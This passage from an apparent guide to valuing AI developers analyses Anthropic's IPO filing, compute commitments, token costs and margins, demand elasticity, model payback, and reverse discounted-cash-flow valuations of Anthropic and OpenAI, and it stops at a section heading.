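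In *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, Rijo (2026) calculates from the original prospectus that the company owes at least $269 billion to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Those three also run the marketplaces that bring in nearly half of Anthropic's sales.

Payments run to 2045. About $69.8 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026, just over four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. About $447.5 billion is due through 2030.

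### Fixed payments and customers who can leave

Many of Anthropic's customers pay for what they use and haven't committed to keep buying, while some of its computing contracts require payment even for capacity it doesn't use. Suppose a company has $100 million of revenue and pays $60 million for computing and $30 million for everything else, leaving a profit of $10 million. Then sales fall by a fifth. If the computing bill also falls by a fifth, the company still makes $2 million. If a contract fixes the bill at $60 million, the company loses $10 million.

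Fixed payments help when sales rise. If sales grow by a fifth and the contracted capacity can handle the growth, the company with the fixed bill makes $30 million, compared with $18 million for the company whose bill grows with sales. The commitments are a bet on growth that increases both the possible gain and the possible loss.

Committing to too little capacity is also expensive, as it was for Anthropic in the third quarter. The company has not published how much extra it paid for the $5 billion of short-term computing. If long-term contracts would have cost a quarter less, it would have saved $1.25 billion and made an operating profit of about $700 million instead of a loss.

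The payments through 2030 average about $105 billion a year. To earn $2.08 for each of those dollars, as it did in the second quarter, Anthropic would need average revenue of about $219 billion a year, more than three times its third-quarter pace. For context, Peterson cites a Reuters report that the company forecasts $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028, so the contracts look roughly in line with what Anthropic expects to sell. But if revenue stopped growing at $80 billion a year, the payments would exceed it. Ending the SpaceX deal might reduce them to an average of about $80 billion a year, which would still leave nothing for staff, marketplace fees or other costs.

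Anthropic is in little danger of missing payments over the next year. At the end of September, before the share sale, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. With the proceeds, it has more than three times what it owes in the following twelve months. The risk is greater towards the end of the decade, when the payments will be larger and the company may have spent much of that money.

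So far, customers have stayed and spent more. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900 percent, meaning a typical group of customers now spends about nine times what it did a year earlier. Most of them started small, though, so the figure reflects how fast they adopted AI more than how loyal they are. Lorica points out that models released in the six months before September brought in more than 80 percent of third-quarter revenue. Customers who switch so readily to Anthropic's newest model may be able to switch to a competitor's just as easily.

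*Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's five largest customers provided about 25 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Another 5 to 7 percent, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers Anthropic later found to be breaking its rules. Fried reports that some outside experts suspect much of this was distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic would lose sales if it enforced the rules, but tolerating distillation could help its competitors.

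The damage from a fall in Anthropic's sales would depend partly on the cause. If customers moved to a competitor, that competitor would need more computing capacity, and Anthropic might be able to rent out some of its own if its contracts allow it. If demand for AI fell everywhere, capacity would be cheap and hard to rent out just when Anthropic most needed the money. A valuation that treats Anthropic's computing commitments as an ordinary running cost will understate the damage in the second case.

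### OpenAI's reported finances

OpenAI is still a private company and has published no audited accounts, so its figures come from its own announcements and from reporting on private documents. Peterson collects most of these figures.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025 | $4.585 billion (audited) | Annualised pace above $20 billion (unaudited) |
| Latest known sales | $16.956 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (unaudited) | About $2 billion a month in March 2026 (unaudited) |
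| Operating loss in 2025 | About $8.1 billion (audited) | No audited figure published |
| Free cash flow | About $3.45 billion in the first half of 2026 (unaudited) | Deficit of $278 billion over 2026–2030 (private projection) |
| Computing | $447.5 billion of signed commitments through 2030 | $856 billion of spending (private projection) |
| Revenue forecast | $190–200 billion in 2028 | $350 billion in 2030 |

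OpenAI was taking in $2 billion a month, or about $6 billion a quarter. That is more than Anthropic's $4.7 billion in the first quarter but only about half of what Anthropic took in during the second. The OpenAI figure dates from March, so it doesn't show which company was larger by December.

The two companies' cash flow figures are not directly comparable, though they make Anthropic look much safer than OpenAI. Anthropic's figure is a six-month result from before its largest commitments fall due, while OpenAI's is a five-year forecast that includes a huge expansion of computing capacity. Anthropic could also have years of negative cash flow as it takes delivery of the capacity it has ordered.

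OpenAI's projected deficit averages $55.6 billion a year, and investors or lenders will have to supply the money. The $122 billion that investors committed in March covers less than half of the total deficit. If OpenAI raised the remaining $156 billion by selling shares at that round's valuation of $852 billion, the new investors would own about 15 percent of the company. Existing shareholders would then receive a smaller part of any later profit, even if every forecast came true.

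## Work out the profit on tokens and on each model

OpenAI's projected deficit of $278 billion could mean that the company sells tokens for less than they cost to produce, or that it earns a good profit on tokens and spends even more on new models and data centres. Enough growth might eventually pay for the research if tokens are profitable, but growth makes the losses worse if they are not. Company-wide accounts combine the profit or loss on tokens with the spending on development, so an investor has to estimate the profit on tokens separately, then ask whether a model earns back its development cost before a better one replaces it.

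### The cost of a million tokens

The cost of a token depends mainly on the rent for the chips, how many tokens they can produce per second, and how much of their capacity customers use. The cost of a million tokens is the hourly rent divided by the number of tokens produced in an hour, in millions.

Suppose a developer rents eight chips at $3 an hour each, or $24 an hour. At full load the chips produce 10,000 tokens a second, which is 36 million an hour, so a million tokens cost $24 divided by 36, or $0.67. But developers need enough chips for their busiest hours, and some sit idle at night. At half load the rent is the same but the chips produce only 18 million tokens an hour, so the cost per million tokens doubles to $1.33.

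| Load (hypothetical) | Cost per million tokens | Margin at a $15 price | Margin at a $3 price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0.67 | 96% | 78% |
| 50% | $1.33 | 91% | 56% |
| 20% | $3.33 | 78% | Loss of 11% |

Idle chips matter much more to a developer that charges $3 than to one that charges $15. At one-fifth load, the first loses money on every token, while the second still keeps more than three-quarters of the price.

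The example includes only the cost of chips. A marketplace fee of 16 percent, for instance, would take another $0.48 from a $3 sale. The example also counts only the tokens that the model writes. Reading a token costs less than writing one, because a model reads a whole prompt in a single pass but writes its answer one token at a time (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*). For the median model in the paper's data, the price of writing a token was three times the price of reading one.

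### Why costs and revenue per token vary

Batching means serving many users' requests together. To write each token, the chips have to load the model's parameters from memory, and with batching one load serves everyone in the batch. Suppose the eight chips reach 10,000 tokens a second by serving 200 users at 50 tokens a second each. With only 40 users, they would write 2,000 tokens a second, and a million tokens would cost $3.33. (In practice each user would get somewhat faster answers, so the increase would be smaller.)

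Long conversations limit batching because each one takes up memory while it runs. MBI Deep Dives' *The Fat-Tailed Economics of AI* summarises an argument by the writer Anjali Shrivastava that a developer can't know the cost of a token in advance, because a burst of long requests can fill the memory and slow everything down. In a standard model, the work of looking back over the conversation grows roughly in proportion to its length, so the article overstates the growth when it claims that the 10,000th word takes "exponentially" more computing than the first. Even so, a commenter on the LessWrong essay *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters* estimated that a developer might have to charge $10 to $25 per million written tokens to break even on conversations a million tokens long. Anthropic was charging $25 for Opus 4.7 at the time, so its margin on very long jobs may have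 been thin.

Caching saves work when a model reads the same text repeatedly. The job with 500,000 tokens read and 50,000 written costs $3 on Opus 5.5 without caching. If an agent rereads the same program files at every step, 400,000 of the tokens it reads might be repeats. At a tenth of the usual price for repeats, the bill would fall to $1.56. The average price per token would drop by almost half, though the developer hasn't changed its price list. Its profit would fall by less than its revenue, since cached tokens also cost little to serve.

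Routing means sending each request to the cheapest model that can handle it. A developer that does this inside a flat-price subscription lowers its costs without changing its revenue, but when customers do it themselves, the saving comes out of the developer's revenue. A customer who moves 60 percent of its tokens from a $15 model to a $3 model cuts its bill by 48 percent. Peterson gives caching and routing as examples of technical improvements that help users but can reduce a developer's sales.

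Free users add to an AI company's costs. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, cites reporting that in 2025 OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on inference for paying users and around $4 billion on inference for everyone else, against revenue of about $13.1 billion. If OpenAI had served only its paying users, its gross margin would have been about 66 percent, but the reported margin on all inference was 33 percent. A company that records free use as a marketing expense can therefore report a gross margin about twice as high without earning any more money.

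With flat subscriptions, the developer's profit depends on how much each subscriber uses. In *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, Willison (2026) describes paying $200 for a month of two $100 plans, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, and using tokens that would have cost $2,180 at metered prices. Metered prices include a profit, so the developers did not necessarily lose the $1,980 difference. If computing costs 9 percent of the metered price, as in the $15 example at half load, those tokens cost about $194 to produce and the plans roughly broke even. If it costs 44 percent, as in the $3 example, the developers lost almost $770. Subscribers who use less make up for some of such losses.

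Large customers no longer get such a good deal. Willison reports that Anthropic moved its enterprise plan to $20 a seat plus metered prices for all use, and that OpenAI made a similar change in April 2026. But some companies use cheaper personal plans, which accounted for 28 percent of corporate spending on OpenAI's chat products in February 2026, according to data from the payments company Ramp in Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI*.

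### Prices and margins in 2026

In March, Axios wrote that AI might never be as cheap again, because developers would have to show profits before listing their shares. The prices of models released the next month seemed to confirm this. Willison notes that GPT-5.5 cost twice as much per token as GPT-5.4. Opus 4.7 cost about 1.4 times as much as Opus 4.6, counting the extra tokens it splits the same text into.

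By October, however, customers were paying much less on average. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reports that an index from the data company Silicon Data had fallen 54 percent from its late-May peak of $2.07 per million tokens. Ramp's index of what businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic had fallen 48 percent from its February peak of $1.22. Part of the decline came from price cuts by both companies. But customers also moved work to cheaper models, and AI agents used more cached tokens, so the indexes overstate how much the price of any particular model fell.

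Margins are harder to find than prices. Tunguz reports in *Revenue per megawatt* that Anthropic spent $1.94 on computing for every dollar of revenue in 2024, a gross margin of −94 percent. Axios puts its 2025 margin at about 40 percent. For 2026, Tunguz quotes Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, who said that computing capacity costs $10 million to $15 million per megawatt and that Anthropic's revenue had gone as high as $50 million per megawatt. That would be a margin of 70 to 80 percent, but the $50 million is Anthropic's highest figure so far, and its average could be much lower.

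In the second quarter, Anthropic earned $2.08 in revenue for each dollar it spent on computing, so computing took up about 48 percent of revenue. Since part of that spending went into training and experiments, the margin on serving customers must have been higher than 52 percent. That margin may have been lower in the third quarter, when Anthropic cut its prices and rented expensive short-term capacity.

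A company can lose money overall and still profit on each query, and Anthropic's figures suggest that it profits on the average query. Axios also claims that a developer effectively loses money on every complex query, but a better reason for caution is that Microsoft reportedly sells OpenAI computing at below-market rates. If a company with a 30 percent gross margin had to pay 20 percent more for computing, its margin would fall to 16 percent.

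### How fast a fixed level of capability gets cheaper

Epoch AI now estimates that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach particular scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. For example, a version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75 percent on difficult science questions in January 2025 at about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score at $0.0004 a question.

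The cost of a given score falls fastest at the start, by 66 percent a quarter when the score is newly reached and 32 percent a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge extra for a new capability before competitors catch up. A commenter on their article suggested that investor subsidies may explain some of the decline, in which case the cost of producing tokens has fallen more slowly than prices.

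*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower decline, using 21,024 listed prices for 3,208 models. In the September version, prices adjusted for quality roughly halved each year, while the listed price of an unchanged model fell only about 10 percent. The result depends heavily on how quality is measured. Leaving out tests whose answers may have leaked into the models' training data barely changed the ranking of models, but it changed the estimated decline by 0.49 log points a year, most of the original estimate of 0.73. Zhu also found no clear decline in the price of a completed task, because newer models use many more tokens to reason through each task.

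This last result matters most for revenue, because a customer who pays half as much per token but uses twice as many tokens on each task spends the same amount. Demirer and colleagues also found that the average price per token stayed fairly constant during 2025, although the price of GPT-4-level performance had fallen about 1,000-fold in two years. Customers kept moving to better models instead of buying the old performance at the lower price.

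However, falling prices are a serious threat to the developer of any one model. If the market price of its capability starts at $15 and falls 47 percent a quarter, it reaches $1.18 after a year, which is below the $1.33 cost in the half-load example. Better chips and software would lower the developer's costs too, but competition can push prices down faster. But developers of closed models seldom cut the price of an existing model. Demirer and colleagues found that these prices changed in only 1.8 percent of weekly observations. Customers leave for newer models instead, and none of the ten most used models in December 2025 had existed ten months earlier.

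### How demand responds to lower prices

Price elasticity is the percentage change in the amount people buy when the price rises by one percent. At an elasticity of −1, a small price cut leaves total spending unchanged because extra sales make up for the lower price. If demand responds more strongly, spending rises. Investors often hope for this and call it the Jevons paradox, after the observation that using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption of it.

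Demirer and colleagues measured elasticity using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can choose among hundreds of models and several companies often host the same open-weight model at different prices. They compared sales of the same model across hosts to separate the effect of price from the effect of quality. The analysis used 32,539 observations, each covering one model at one host on one day, and accounted for speed, delay and the prompt length each host accepts.

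Adjusting only for the date and these features of the service gave an elasticity of −0.55. This understates the response to price, because better models cost more and attract more use. Adjusting for the model gave −1.08. The preferred estimate, which also adjusted for lasting differences between hosts and daily changes in each model's popularity, was −1.11. At that elasticity, a 10 percent price cut increases token use by about 12 percent and revenue by about 1 percent.

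The margin of error runs from about −0.7 to −1.5, so the data can't show whether a price cut would raise or lower revenue. More importantly, many of the extra customers at a cheaper host came from other hosts of the same model. If every host cut its price, each would win fewer customers, so demand across the whole market must be less sensitive to price than −1.11. Demirer and colleagues conclude that lower prices probably don't raise total spending in the short run. Their study covers only open-weight models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that is popular with start-ups and automatically sends some requests to cheaper hosts. Over several years, demand could respond much more, as companies find new uses for AI and rebuild their work around it.

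A price cut can raise revenue but reduce profit. Suppose a developer sells a million tokens for $3 at a cost of $1.33, then halves the price. At an elasticity of −1.11, it sells 2.16 million tokens and its revenue rises 8 percent to $3.24. But its gross profit falls from $1.67 to $0.36, because it earns 17 cents per million tokens after the cut. If its cost per token had also halved, gross profit would have risen 8 percent along with revenue.

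Recent spending data fit an elasticity near −1, at least over a few months. Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian told Phillips that businesses' token use had kept rising while their spending stayed flat for two months in a row, the first time Ramp had seen this. Anthropic did better in the third quarter, when greater use more than made up for its price cuts.

Usage can also rise much faster than revenue even when nobody cuts prices. The cloud company Vercel runs a gateway that passes requests from customers' software to many developers' models. According to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), total token volume on the gateway rose 59 percent in July 2026, and OpenAI's share of it reached 12.8 percent, up from the 10.3 percent reported for June in Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). OpenAI's volume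 therefore nearly doubled, but its average price per token was only 58 percent of June's, so the value of its tokens at list prices rose about 15 percent.

The reason was that 85 percent of OpenAI's added volume went to GPT-5-Nano, the cheapest model in its family. Since this was a change in which models people used, it is weak evidence of how demand responds to price. One month is also weak evidence of a trend. In June the opposite happened, as OpenAI's share of tokens fell and its share of spending rose. Vercel values everything at list prices, so its figures leave out any discounts. The effect on profit is unclear because a small model also costs less to run. Still, the July figures show why an investor can't treat growth in tokens as growth in sales.

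### How long a model takes to pay for itself

The profit on tokens has to pay for developing the model. Suppose a model costs $12 billion to develop and earns $1.5 billion a month after the cost of serving customers. It pays for itself in eight months. If a better model replaces it after six months, it has earned only $9 billion, a loss of $3 billion. If it lasts a year, it earns $18 billion, a profit of $6 billion.

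This assumes that the monthly contribution stays the same until the model is displaced. If it falls by 10 percent each month as customers drift away, the developer does not recover the $12 billion until the sixteenth month. If it falls by 13 percent each month, the developer never recovers the money, because the contributions would total only about $11.5 billion even if the model stayed on sale forever. Small differences in how long customers stay can therefore determine whether a model makes money.

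Dario Amodei has argued that Anthropic's models can each be profitable while the company loses money. In his example, as Dubach relays it, a model costs $100 million to train and brings in $200 million. In the same year that it receives the $200 million, the company spends $1 billion training a successor, so it reports a loss of $800 million. If the successor then brings in $2 billion while the company spends $10 billion on the next model, the loss grows to $8 billion, even though both finished models were profitable.

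However, the example compares training costs with revenue and leaves out the cost of serving customers. If inference costs half of the $200 million in revenue, the model only just recovers its training cost. At a 30 percent gross margin, it makes a gross profit of $60 million and loses $40 million after training costs.

### What GPT-5 earned

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and replaced it with GPT-5.2 on December 11. Sevilla and colleagues estimated GPT-5's profits from public reporting, then revised their figures in March 2026 after feedback from people familiar with the matter. OpenAI doesn't publish revenue for each model, so the estimate covers everything the company sold during those four months.

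| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $6 billion |
| Inference, including free users | $4 billion |
| Gross profit | $2 billion |
| Staff who run and support the models | $1 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $0.5 billion |
| Legal, office and administrative costs | $0.2 billion |
| Research and development in the four months before release | $5 billion |

The gross margin was about 30 percent, with a plausible range of 25 to 45 percent. After other running costs, OpenAI roughly broke even before paying for any research. It also reportedly owed Microsoft about 20 percent of its revenue, or $1.2 billion, which would have left it with a loss.

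OpenAI's gross profit therefore covered only about 40 percent of the research bill. At a gross profit of $0.5 billion a month, GPT-5 would have needed ten months to pay for itself, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three.

The $5 billion is a rough measure of GPT-5's cost. Sevilla and colleagues counted OpenAI's research spending between the release of o3 in April 2025 and the release of GPT-5. This leaves out earlier work that GPT-5 relied on but includes work that will help later models. The revenue figure overstates what GPT-5 earned, since some customers were paying for older models or would have subscribed anyway. The conclusion that GPT-5 did not recover its costs in four months is fairly safe, because gross profit would have to be two and a half times as high to change it.

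GPT-5.2 improved the result somewhat. In the model's first three months, OpenAI earned about another $2 billion of gross profit, bringing the total to $4 billion. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that the combined development cost had by then passed $7 billion, and that three more months of sales might have been enough to break even.

Willison (2026), citing a Financial Times report, puts OpenAI's annualised revenue in August at over $40 billion, after GPT-5.6 revived growth in July. That is about $3.3 billion a month, more than twice the average during GPT-5's time. At the same 30 percent margin, gross profit would be about $1 billion a month. But research spending has probably grown too. It was about $15 billion in 2025, and if it rose 2.3-fold in 2026, as OpenAI's research computing did the year before, it would be about $2.9 billion a month. Unless OpenAI's margin has improved a lot, its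 gross profit on tokens is still well below what it spends on research.

Anthropic has done better, earning an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 after paying for all its research. A frontier developer can therefore cover the cost of its next models from current sales, at least for a quarter.

### Whether research is an investment or a running cost

A company's research spending can look like an investment in growth or a cost of staying in business. If it is an investment, a developer could stop training new models and keep profiting from the ones it has. An investor might then value the existing business without subtracting research, just as an investor in a restaurant chain separates the profits of existing restaurants from the cost of opening new ones. If research is a running cost, a developer that stopped doing it would soon lose its customers, and shareholders would never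 receive the profit before research.

People who see research as an investment point out that work on one model helps with the next, and that fast-growing companies often lose money for years. Sevilla and colleagues mention Uber, which built up a deficit of $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year in 2023. Amodei has described a future in which training costs level off because larger models stop being practical or worthwhile, and developers profit from their last generation of models.

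The main counterargument is that customers leave quickly. Kharazian told Phillips that billions of dollars of business spending can move from one provider to another within a month when a new model appears. On Vercel's gateway, 81 percent of the tokens in July went to models that had not been there six months earlier. Sevilla and colleagues therefore compare frontier models to infrastructure that loses value very fast. If training costs leveled off, competitors would have time to catch up, so a developer might have to cut prices just when it expected to start profiting.

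Some critics think the business would lose money even without research. Where's Your Ed At's *Why everybody is losing money on AI* calculates that OpenAI would have lost $2.2 billion in 2024 with no training costs. Sevilla and colleagues, also using figures from The Information, put its operating margin that year at about zero before research and share-based pay. They probably differ largely because they count different costs. By 2026 both companies had far more revenue to spread their fixed costs over, so the 2024 figures are a poor guide to what they could earn now.

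Some research is probably necessary to keep existing customers, and some is optional. Suppose a developer has $30 billion of revenue, has $18 billion left after paying for inference, and spends $5 billion on other running costs and $15 billion on research. It reports a loss of $2 billion. If all the research is optional, the existing business earns $13 billion a year. If the company needs $10 billion of research just to keep its customers, the business earns $3 billion. The $10 billion is the most important number here, but no accounting rule requires a company to estimate it.

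Developers could also make large profits even if they always have to spend heavily on research. A developer that has to spend $15 billion a year on research spends half of its revenue at $30 billion, but only 7.5 percent at $200 billion. Its profits therefore depend on whether the necessary spending grows with the market. It might, because a larger market gives every competitor a reason to spend more on winning it.

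AI companies' accounts could help settle whether research is mostly an investment or a running cost if they reported revenue by model and separated the computing costs of inference, training and experiments. If research is mostly an investment, older models should keep earning after rivals release better ones, and research spending should shrink as a share of revenue. If it is mostly a running cost, each model's revenue should collapse soon after a better one appears, and research spending should grow about as fast as sales.

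The evidence from Anthropic is mixed. Its revenue grew far faster than its total computing costs in the year to the second quarter of 2026, as one would expect if research were becoming less of a burden. But most of its third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old, which suggests it can't stop releasing new ones for long.

A sudden profit would not settle the question either. Developers generally record research as an expense when they do it, but the resulting model brings in revenue later. A developer that stopped all research would therefore report much higher profits at once, because it would still be selling models whose research costs it had already recorded. If the research had been necessary, revenue would start to fall only when competitors released better models, perhaps two or three quarters later.

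## Turn expected cash flows into a valuation

A developer's free cash flow depends partly on its margin on tokens and its research spending. Analysts turn forecasts of that cash flow into a price using discounted cash flow valuation, the method sketched earlier for the invented company Marlow.

OpenAI's annualized revenue was $24 billion in March 2026. Suppose revenue grows 40 percent a year for ten years, to $694 billion, while free cash flow rises steadily from minus 10 percent of revenue to 25 percent. Suppose also that cash flow grows 2 percent a year after year ten and that investors want a return of 15 percent a year. The cash flows from the first ten years are then worth about $120 billion today and all later ones about $337 billion, so the company is worth about $457 billion.

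But investors had just valued OpenAI at $852 billion. A reverse valuation calculates the growth that would justify that price. With the other assumptions unchanged, revenue would have to grow 49 percent a year, reaching $1.32 trillion in year ten, which is more than any company has ever had.

### Peterson's formula

Peterson made this calculation for both OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026. For a ten-year forecast, the formula is:

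$$\lambda P = \sum_{t=1}^{10} \frac{R_0\,(R_{10}/R_0)^{t/10}\,m_t}{(1+r)^t} + q\,\frac{R_{10}\,m_{10}\,(1+g)}{(r-g)(1+r)^{10}}$$

$$m_t = m_0 + (m_{10}-m_0)\,\frac{t}{10}$$

The left side is the value to explain. The first term on the right adds up the expected cash flows from the ten forecast years, and the second is the terminal value.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the main case |
|---|---|---|
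| P | Announced price of the whole company | $852 billion for OpenAI, $965 billion for Anthropic |
| λ | Share of the price that the company's operations have to justify | 1 |
| t | Year of the forecast | 1 to 10 |
| R₀ | Annual sales pace at the start | $24 billion for OpenAI, $47 billion for Anthropic |
| R₁₀ | Revenue in year ten | The unknown |
| mₜ | Cash margin in year t, meaning free cash flow as a share of revenue | Rises from −10% (m₀) to 25% (m₁₀) |
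| r | Discount rate | 15% |
| g | Yearly growth after year ten | 2% |
| q | Multiplier that can shrink the terminal value | 1 |

Only the prices and the starting sales come from the companies. Peterson assumed the rest. The unknown appears in every term, so a computer tries different values of R₁₀ until the two sides match. These are some of the years on the path that justifies OpenAI's price:

| Year | Revenue | Cash margin | Free cash flow | Value today |
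|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $36 billion | −6.5% | −$2.3 billion | −$2.0 billion |
| 5 | $178 billion | 7.5% | $13.4 billion | $6.6 billion |
| 8 | $593 billion | 18% | $107 billion | $35 billion |
| 10 | $1,321 billion | 25% | $330 billion | $82 billion |
| All ten years | | | | $211 billion |
| After year ten | | | | $640 billion |

The terminal value is easy to check by hand. Cash flow of $330 billion in year ten grows by 2 percent, to about $337 billion, in year eleven. A buyer at the end of year ten wants a return of 15 percent a year. The company's value rises 2 percent a year along with its cash flow, so the cash has to provide the other 13 percent. The buyer should therefore pay $337 billion divided by 0.13, or about $2.59 trillion. At a 15 percent discount rate, a dollar due in ten years is worth about 25 cents today, so the terminal value is worth about $640 billion today.

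That is 75 percent of the price investors paid for OpenAI in March 2026, and it depends on cash that the company would produce after 2036.

### How much the assumptions matter

Peterson's paper gives the revenue each company would need in year ten under several sets of assumptions.

| Case | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Main case (15% discount rate, 25% cash margin) | $1,321 billion | $1,469 billion |
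| 15% discount rate, 40% cash margin | $797 billion | $879 billion |
| 10% discount rate, 25% cash margin | $571 billion | $638 billion |
| 10% discount rate, 40% cash margin | $347 billion | $386 billion |
| Main case with cash delayed | $1,440 billion | $1,634 billion |
| Main case with half the terminal value | $2,168 billion | $2,389 billion |
| Main case with operations justifying three-quarters of the price | $982 billion | $1,090 billion |

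Lowering the discount rate from 15 to 10 percent reduces the required revenue more than raising the cash margin from 25 to 40 percent does. Together, the two changes cut it by almost three-quarters. OpenAI's sales would then have to grow 31 percent a year instead of 49 percent, and Anthropic's 23 percent instead of 41 percent.

In the delayed case, the companies lose money for five years and break even in the sixth, which raises the revenue they need by only about a tenth. OpenAI may do worse, though. On the main path it makes a net $14.6 billion over its first five years, but it has reportedly projected in private a deficit of $278 billion for 2026 to 2030. If that deficit were spread evenly over the first five years, OpenAI would need $1.63 trillion of revenue in year ten.

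An investor who expects competitors to reduce the company's profits after 2036 might halve the terminal value, which raises the required revenue by more than 60 percent. Even some optimists don't look beyond 2036. In *Chasing New Frontiers*, a report for the investment research firm Morningstar, Khan (2026) expects Anthropic to earn more than its cost of capital over the next ten years. Peterson's main case depends on the company keeping a strong position for much longer.

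Doubling the starting sales figure lowers the required revenue by only 2 to 3 percent, because it mostly changes the early years, which contribute little to the total. So the dispute over how Anthropic and OpenAI count marketplace sales has almost no effect on a reverse valuation, except through the information it provides about margins.

A cash margin of 40 percent would be high even for a successful software company. Peterson compares it with ServiceNow, which sells business software by subscription. On a similar measure, ServiceNow had a margin of 34.5 percent in 2025, or 19.7 percent after subtracting stock-based pay. The consulting firm Accenture had 15.6 percent, or 12.6 percent after subtracting stock-based pay. An AI developer also has to pay for new models out of its revenue, so even 25 percent is a fairly generous assumption.

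### Whether customers would spend enough

The two companies together need $2.79 trillion of revenue in the main case and $733 billion in the most favourable one. Peterson compares these totals with what people and businesses might spend on AI software and services in 2036, including payments for completed work.

| Assumed spending in 2036 | Share needed in the main case | Share needed at 10% and 40% |
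|---|---|---|
| $2 trillion | 140% | 37% |
| $5 trillion | 56% | 15% |
| $10 trillion | 28% | 7% |

A required share of revenue below 100 percent is possible but not necessarily realistic. Suppose customers spend $5 trillion and half of it reaches the companies that supply the models. OpenAI and Anthropic would then need 112 percent of the suppliers' revenue in the main case, which is impossible, and 29 percent in the favourable case, which seems well within reach.

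The size of the market is a guess. Peterson cites a forecast from the research firm Gartner that spending on AI software and services would be about $1 trillion in 2026, though Gartner may count some sales between businesses twice. Growing from $1 trillion to $5 trillion in 2036 would require growth of about 17 percent a year, and reaching $10 trillion would require about 26 percent.

Subscriptions could supply only a small part of the revenue. Peterson imagines OpenAI with 200 million consumer subscriptions, roughly four times the number it reported in February 2026, and 100 million business seats, roughly eleven times the number reported then. At a plausible mix of current prices, they would bring in $53 billion a year. Metered use would have to supply the rest, about $295 billion in the favourable case and $1.27 trillion in the main one.

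Growth of 49 percent a year looks easier to achieve in the next few years than later. Peterson estimates that OpenAI's planned data centres could support about $100 billion of annual revenue by the end of 2028, if they open on time and revenue per unit of power stays at its 2025 level. That growth rate would require only about $72 billion by then.

The test is much harder to pass at higher valuations. In the autumn, OpenAI was discussing a funding round at about $1.43 trillion, and some investors expected Anthropic to list at $2 trillion. At those valuations, the two companies would need $5.37 trillion of revenue in the main case, more than the whole $5 trillion market, or $1.41 trillion in the favourable case. OpenAI has since reduced its target to $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026).

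### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's backers told the Financial Times in August that they expected a valuation of $2 trillion or more, as Gerut (2026) reports. By November, investors feared stricter regulation after the midterm elections, and the Nasdaq had fallen 5.5 percent in a week, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*. On November 10, Anthropic proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share.

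Demand was stronger than that range suggested. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and on November 19 they opened at $111.50, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed at $97.17. The company first sold about 980 million shares for roughly $81 billion (Stan 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The final number was 1.127 billion, exactly 15 percent more, the extra amount that banks running a share sale can usually add. Including $26 billion of non-voting shares for strategic partners such as Google and Nvidia, Anthropic raised about $119.5 billion.

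The most recent price is about $117. *Anthropic Has Jumped 20% Since Its First Close in November* (Moadel, 2026) measures the rise as of December 8. This fits the close of $119.68 in *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (EconoTimes, 2026). EconoTimes also published a close of $91.88 for December 4, but that is probably a mistake, since the shares would have had to rise by more than a quarter in two trading days.

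Reports of Anthropic's total value differ much more than reports of its share price. After the first day, some valued the company at about $1.3 trillion and others at about $1.7 trillion because they multiplied the same price by different numbers of shares. Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News* showed a value of $1.27 trillion when the price was $96, which implies about 13.2 billion issued shares. A fully diluted count adds shares that the company has promised but not yet issued, such as those it owes employees. Anthropic's range valued the company at up to $1.4 trillion on this basis, which implies just under 18 billion shares.

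| Moment | Price per share | Value on issued shares | Value fully diluted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed range, November 10 | $70–78 | $0.9–1.0 trillion | $1.3–1.4 trillion |
| Offering price | $83 | $1.1 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| First trade, November 19 | $111.50 | $1.5 trillion | $2.0 trillion |
| First close, November 19 | $97.17 | $1.3 trillion | $1.7 trillion |
| December 8 | About $117 | $1.5 trillion | $2.1 trillion |

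Moadel gives a third, still lower figure, a market value of about $905 billion in December, which implies only about 7.7 billion shares. Google Finance lists a similar number outstanding, 7.58 billion, and both counts probably leave out some classes of shares.

The fully diluted value is the best to compare with a forecast of the company's total cash flow, because the holders of the promised shares will eventually claim part of that cash. It is slightly too high if employees have to pay something for their shares. Within three weeks of listing, Anthropic's fully diluted value had reached the $2 trillion that its backers hoped for.

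### What the listing price requires

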